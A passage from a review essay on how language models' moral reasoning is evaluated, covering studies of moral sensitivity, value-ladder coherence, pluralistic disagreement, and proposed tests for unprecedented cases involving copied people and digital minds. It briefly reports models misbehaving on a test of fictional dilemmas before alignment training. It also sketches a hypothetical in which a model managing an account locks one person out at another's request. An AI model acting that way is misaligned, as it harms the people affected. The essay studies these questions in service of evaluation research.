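On the published dilemmas, four of the six models were better than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, and its β of 0.33 means assessors would be expected to prefer its answer about 58 percent of the time. On the unpublished stories, no model was better than ordinary people and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest β, −0.35, which corresponds to about 41 percent. But once the features had been identified, the models were about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else.

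It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to novelty. The stories in the second experiment were unpublished, but they also described different problems, with more irrelevant detail and less morally loaded language. The comparison also somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

In July 2026 four of the same researchers and a new colleague published a much more favorable result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, first without distractions and then with them. The distraction was an unrelated emotional story placed before the case, irrelevant details added to it, or an old chat about something else. A separate program measured how similar in meaning each model's two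 lists were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the distractions seemed to make little difference to what the models noticed.

Both the models and the test changed between the two studies. In 2025 people judged whether an answer had picked out what mattered. In 2026 the researchers compared each model only with itself, so a model that overlooked the octopus's intelligence both times would not have scored lower for it. The 2026 cases were probably easier too. GPT-5.4, one of the eight models tested, wrote them, and the researchers favored those that scored highest on a dictionary of morally charged words, which they had deliberately removed from the 2025 cases.

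The newer result is still informative, because some distractions made a much smaller model's two lists differ about as much as lists for unrelated cases. The distractions also changed the number of features that most of the eight models listed. The researchers think this mainly reflects how finely the models divided up the same content, but they can't rule out that some of the changes were moral.

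Both studies may be right. Current models probably keep track of clearly stated moral facts despite distractions, but the later study doesn't show that they would now do better than people on the octopus story. It also doesn't test novelty in any strong sense, because an irrelevant chat beforehand doesn't change the moral problem. Lazar writes that sensitivity to written cases "basically seems solved" on this test, but allows that the test may be too easy. He adds that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already noticed most of what matters. His group has since labeled 190 clips of first-person video, which contain far more that a model must learn to ignore than written cases do.

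### Coherence away from the training data

A model might judge single cases sensibly without a stable view that connects them. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such a view with "value ladders." Each ladder contains seven versions of an outcome, from the least to the most desirable. One ladder runs from ten minutes of a faint flicker of contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness of someone's life.

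The researchers then had models choose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. They repeated each choice twenty times. However much a model values alligators, it shouldn't choose the happiness less often as the happiness increases. If *p*₁ is how often it chooses the lowest version and *p*₇ how often it chooses the highest, a coherent model should satisfy

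*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

A web summary of *Incoherent Values?* shows that one model, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, failed twice on questions about the alligator. It chose ordinary happiness less often than mild happiness, and the most intense happiness less often than the next most intense.

The researchers tested 100 ladders against 30 alternatives each, using 16 models or settings. On average, only 59.5 percent of the sequences never went down. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so they could evidently recognize the order. Letting a model reason before answering often improved results more than using a larger model. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, rose from 25.3 to 58.2 percent with reasoning, while the full-size model scored 41.3 percent without it.

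The test is strict because a sequence passes only if all six steps go the right way. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that about 92 percent of steps went the right way, which is much less alarming. But the test is also lenient because it passes flat sequences, so a model that always chose the alligator would pass. This may have helped the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which passed 80.1 percent of the time. A separate test found a reliable trend in only 58 percent of that model's comparisons, the lowest share of all.

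The models were more coherent on some subjects than others. With reasoning on, they averaged 89 percent on ladders about life and species, 43 percent on religion and 39 percent on personal freedom. This might fit Lazar's hypothesis, untested when he described it, that models are less coherent on cases further from their post-training data. The one model tested without post-training passed only 10.1 percent of the time, as one would expect if post-training creates the coherence.

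The paper also suggests another explanation for the differences between subjects. People disagree about religion and freedom, so models may reproduce the contradictions in their training text. The scores aren't enough to show which explanation is right, partly because they rest on so few ladders: one about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. A better test would include subjects on which people mostly agree but models get little post-training, where Lazar's hypothesis predicts incoherence. It would also include subjects on which people disagree but models get a lot of post-training, where the other explanation predicts incoherence.

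Anthropic's researchers have found that alignment training sometimes carries over to new situations and sometimes doesn't. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved scores on it, but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Going from giving good advice to behaving well is a bigger step than going from one dilemma to another that wasn't in the training data. The results suggest that teaching reasons may carry over better than teaching examples of the right answer.

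*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since some methods may carry over well even if most don't. Both concern situations that are new relative to post-training, and neither shows what a model would do with a problem that no community has settled.

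### Can disagreement stand in for unsettled practice?

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In one, a person could afford to pay for a brother's graduate degree but had two children and didn't want to. To reduce the risk that models would remember the forum's verdicts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in a more neutral form. They kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that the same model never flagged as resembling posts from the forum. The wording of the dilemmas was therefore new, though the models may have read the original stories.

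The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, and measured the gap between them:

gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's verdicts that did|

The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, which were GPT models, and 0.22 for a panel of different models. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gaps rose to about 0.34 and 0.30, respectively. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people.

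Some of the increase comes from how the gap is defined. If 95 percent of people agree and a model always sides with the majority, the gap is only 0.05. If people are evenly divided and the model always gives the same verdict, the gap is 0.5, whichever verdict that is. A model that answered at random would match an evenly divided public, but its answers would be useless as advice. The study shows that models tend to give one answer where people give two, but not that they judge divided cases badly. The tendency matters if millions of people consult the same few models.

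Nobody can collect settled verdicts on unprecedented cases, and cases that divide people are a poor substitute because people also disagree about familiar cases. Those who disagree about the brother's degree, like those who disagree about abortion, have plenty of experience to draw on. They have seen relatives refuse such requests and know what happened afterwards.

People can also agree about something they have never experienced. Suppose a poll found that 90 percent of people thought a newly made copy of a person had no claim on the original's house. That agreement might not last once people encountered homeless copies. So the level of agreement doesn't show whether a practice exists. Testers can still use divided cases for the more modest purpose of checking whether a model can identify when people are divided, by comparing its answers with a survey.

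### Testing a model when no verdict is settled

The main studies made their cases new in quite different ways, but hardly any of the cases were new to human experience.

| Study | What was new about the test cases | New to human experience? |
|---|---|---|
| An and Du | Dilemmas held back from training | no |
| Liu and colleagues | Situations held back from training | no |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Familiar values paired with different styles | no |
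| Kilov and colleagues | Unpublished stories with irrelevant detail | no, though the octopus dinner is debatable |
| *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* | Newly generated cases with added distractions | no |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Better and worse versions of outcomes | mostly no |
| *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | Forum dilemmas in new words | no |

A limited search found no tests of how models judge disputes about copied people, digital minds or other cases without human precedent. The closest are five ladders in Ajayi and colleagues' study that concern whether AI systems matter morally. These make up only a twentieth of the ladders behind the overall scores, and the test measures whether a model's preferences are consistent, not how it handles a dispute. The experiments on models' self-concept cover copying, but they test how a model regards its own copies, not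 what it thinks copies owe one another.

One reason for the gap may be that digital minds are, for now, what *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls "largely hypothetical". Testers could examine several other things even without settled verdicts to score against.

A tester can detect inconsistency in a model's answers about a new moral case without knowing which view of the case is right. Once Shriya has become two women, A and B, one view is that either can give the promised lectures for both. Another is that each must give them, and a third is that only the woman in the original body must. A tester could ask a model, in four separate conversations, who has broken the promise if both women lecture, if only A does, if only B does, and if neither does. Each question has four possible answers (nobody, A, B or both), so there are 4⁴ = 256 patterns of answers, and only three of them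 fit one of these views. Because a model might reasonably hold some other view, the tester should ask it to state its rule first and then check its answers against that rule.

Ladders would work here too. In the case where Shriya dies and is restored from a backup made before her promise, a tester could vary the backup's age from one day to thirty years. People may disagree about whether the age matters, but hardly anyone would say that losing more of her life binds her more strongly to the promise. A model's readiness to hold her to it should therefore stay the same or fall as the backup gets older.

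**Quality of reasons.** A consistent model may still hold a foolish view, so a tester also needs to examine its reasons. Lazar's group counts an answer as reasonable if it is well argued and falls within a range that society accepts. Society has no established range for Shriya's lectures, so a tester can apply only the first requirement. Written criteria could make that requirement more precise. In the Cosmos Institute essay, Lazar reports that the best models met about 60 to 70 percent of the criteria philosophers wrote for MoReBench. When his group asked models to write the criteria instead, the score rose as high as 89 percent.

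The criteria for an unprecedented case should be ones that people on every side of the dispute accept. In the lectures case, they might include noticing that "the promiser must keep the promise" assumes a single promiser, considering the audience as well as both women, and explaining where the comparison with a joint debt fails. But a model can learn to recite these points from philosophers' discussions of duplicates, so the test should include cases nobody has written about, such as the mother who wants her donated memory back.

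A good answer should also say what other information would help, such as the background facts that Wilkes found missing from stories about people who split. Kilov and colleagues test for something similar by asking assessors which answer better identifies missing information. On the unpublished stories, Gemini 1.5 Flash did this better than ordinary people but was worse at noticing the relevant facts it had been given.

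**Recognizing that a case is open.** A model should be able to tell an unsettled question from a settled one. Testing this requires a mixture of cases: open ones like the lectures, old and easy ones like the missed housewarming, and new but easy ones like the torture of a copy for fun. A simple score would be

(share of open cases that the model treats as open) − (share of settled cases that it treats as open)

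A model scores 0 if it labels every case difficult (1 − 1) or is confident about every case (0 − 0). Including the tortured copy prevents a model from scoring well by hedging whenever the word "copy" appears. Somebody still has to decide which cases are open, and a person who thinks the lectures are obviously a joint debt will deny that the lecture case is open. A tester could ask a varied panel which cases are open and leave out any on which its members disagree.

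A model's caution about digital minds might also come from its developer's policy. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, points out that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights. A model trained this way might call a question about a copied AI open because it has learned to avoid the subject. A tester could check by presenting the same dispute twice, once about a copied AI and once about a human duplicated by some future machine. If the model is confident about the human copy's claim to the house but evasive about the AI's, it should be able to explain what difference between them justifies the different answers.

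Lazar distinguishes knowing which reasons apply from acting on them, and nearly all existing tests measure only the knowledge. Suppose a model manages Shriya's bank account. A asks it to lock B out, and an hour later B asks it to lock A out. The model might write an excellent essay on personal identity and still obey whichever woman asked first. A tester could offer the model several actions and see whether it prefers one that can be undone, such as freezing large payments while letting both women buy food, to one that settles who owns the account before anyone has considered the question.
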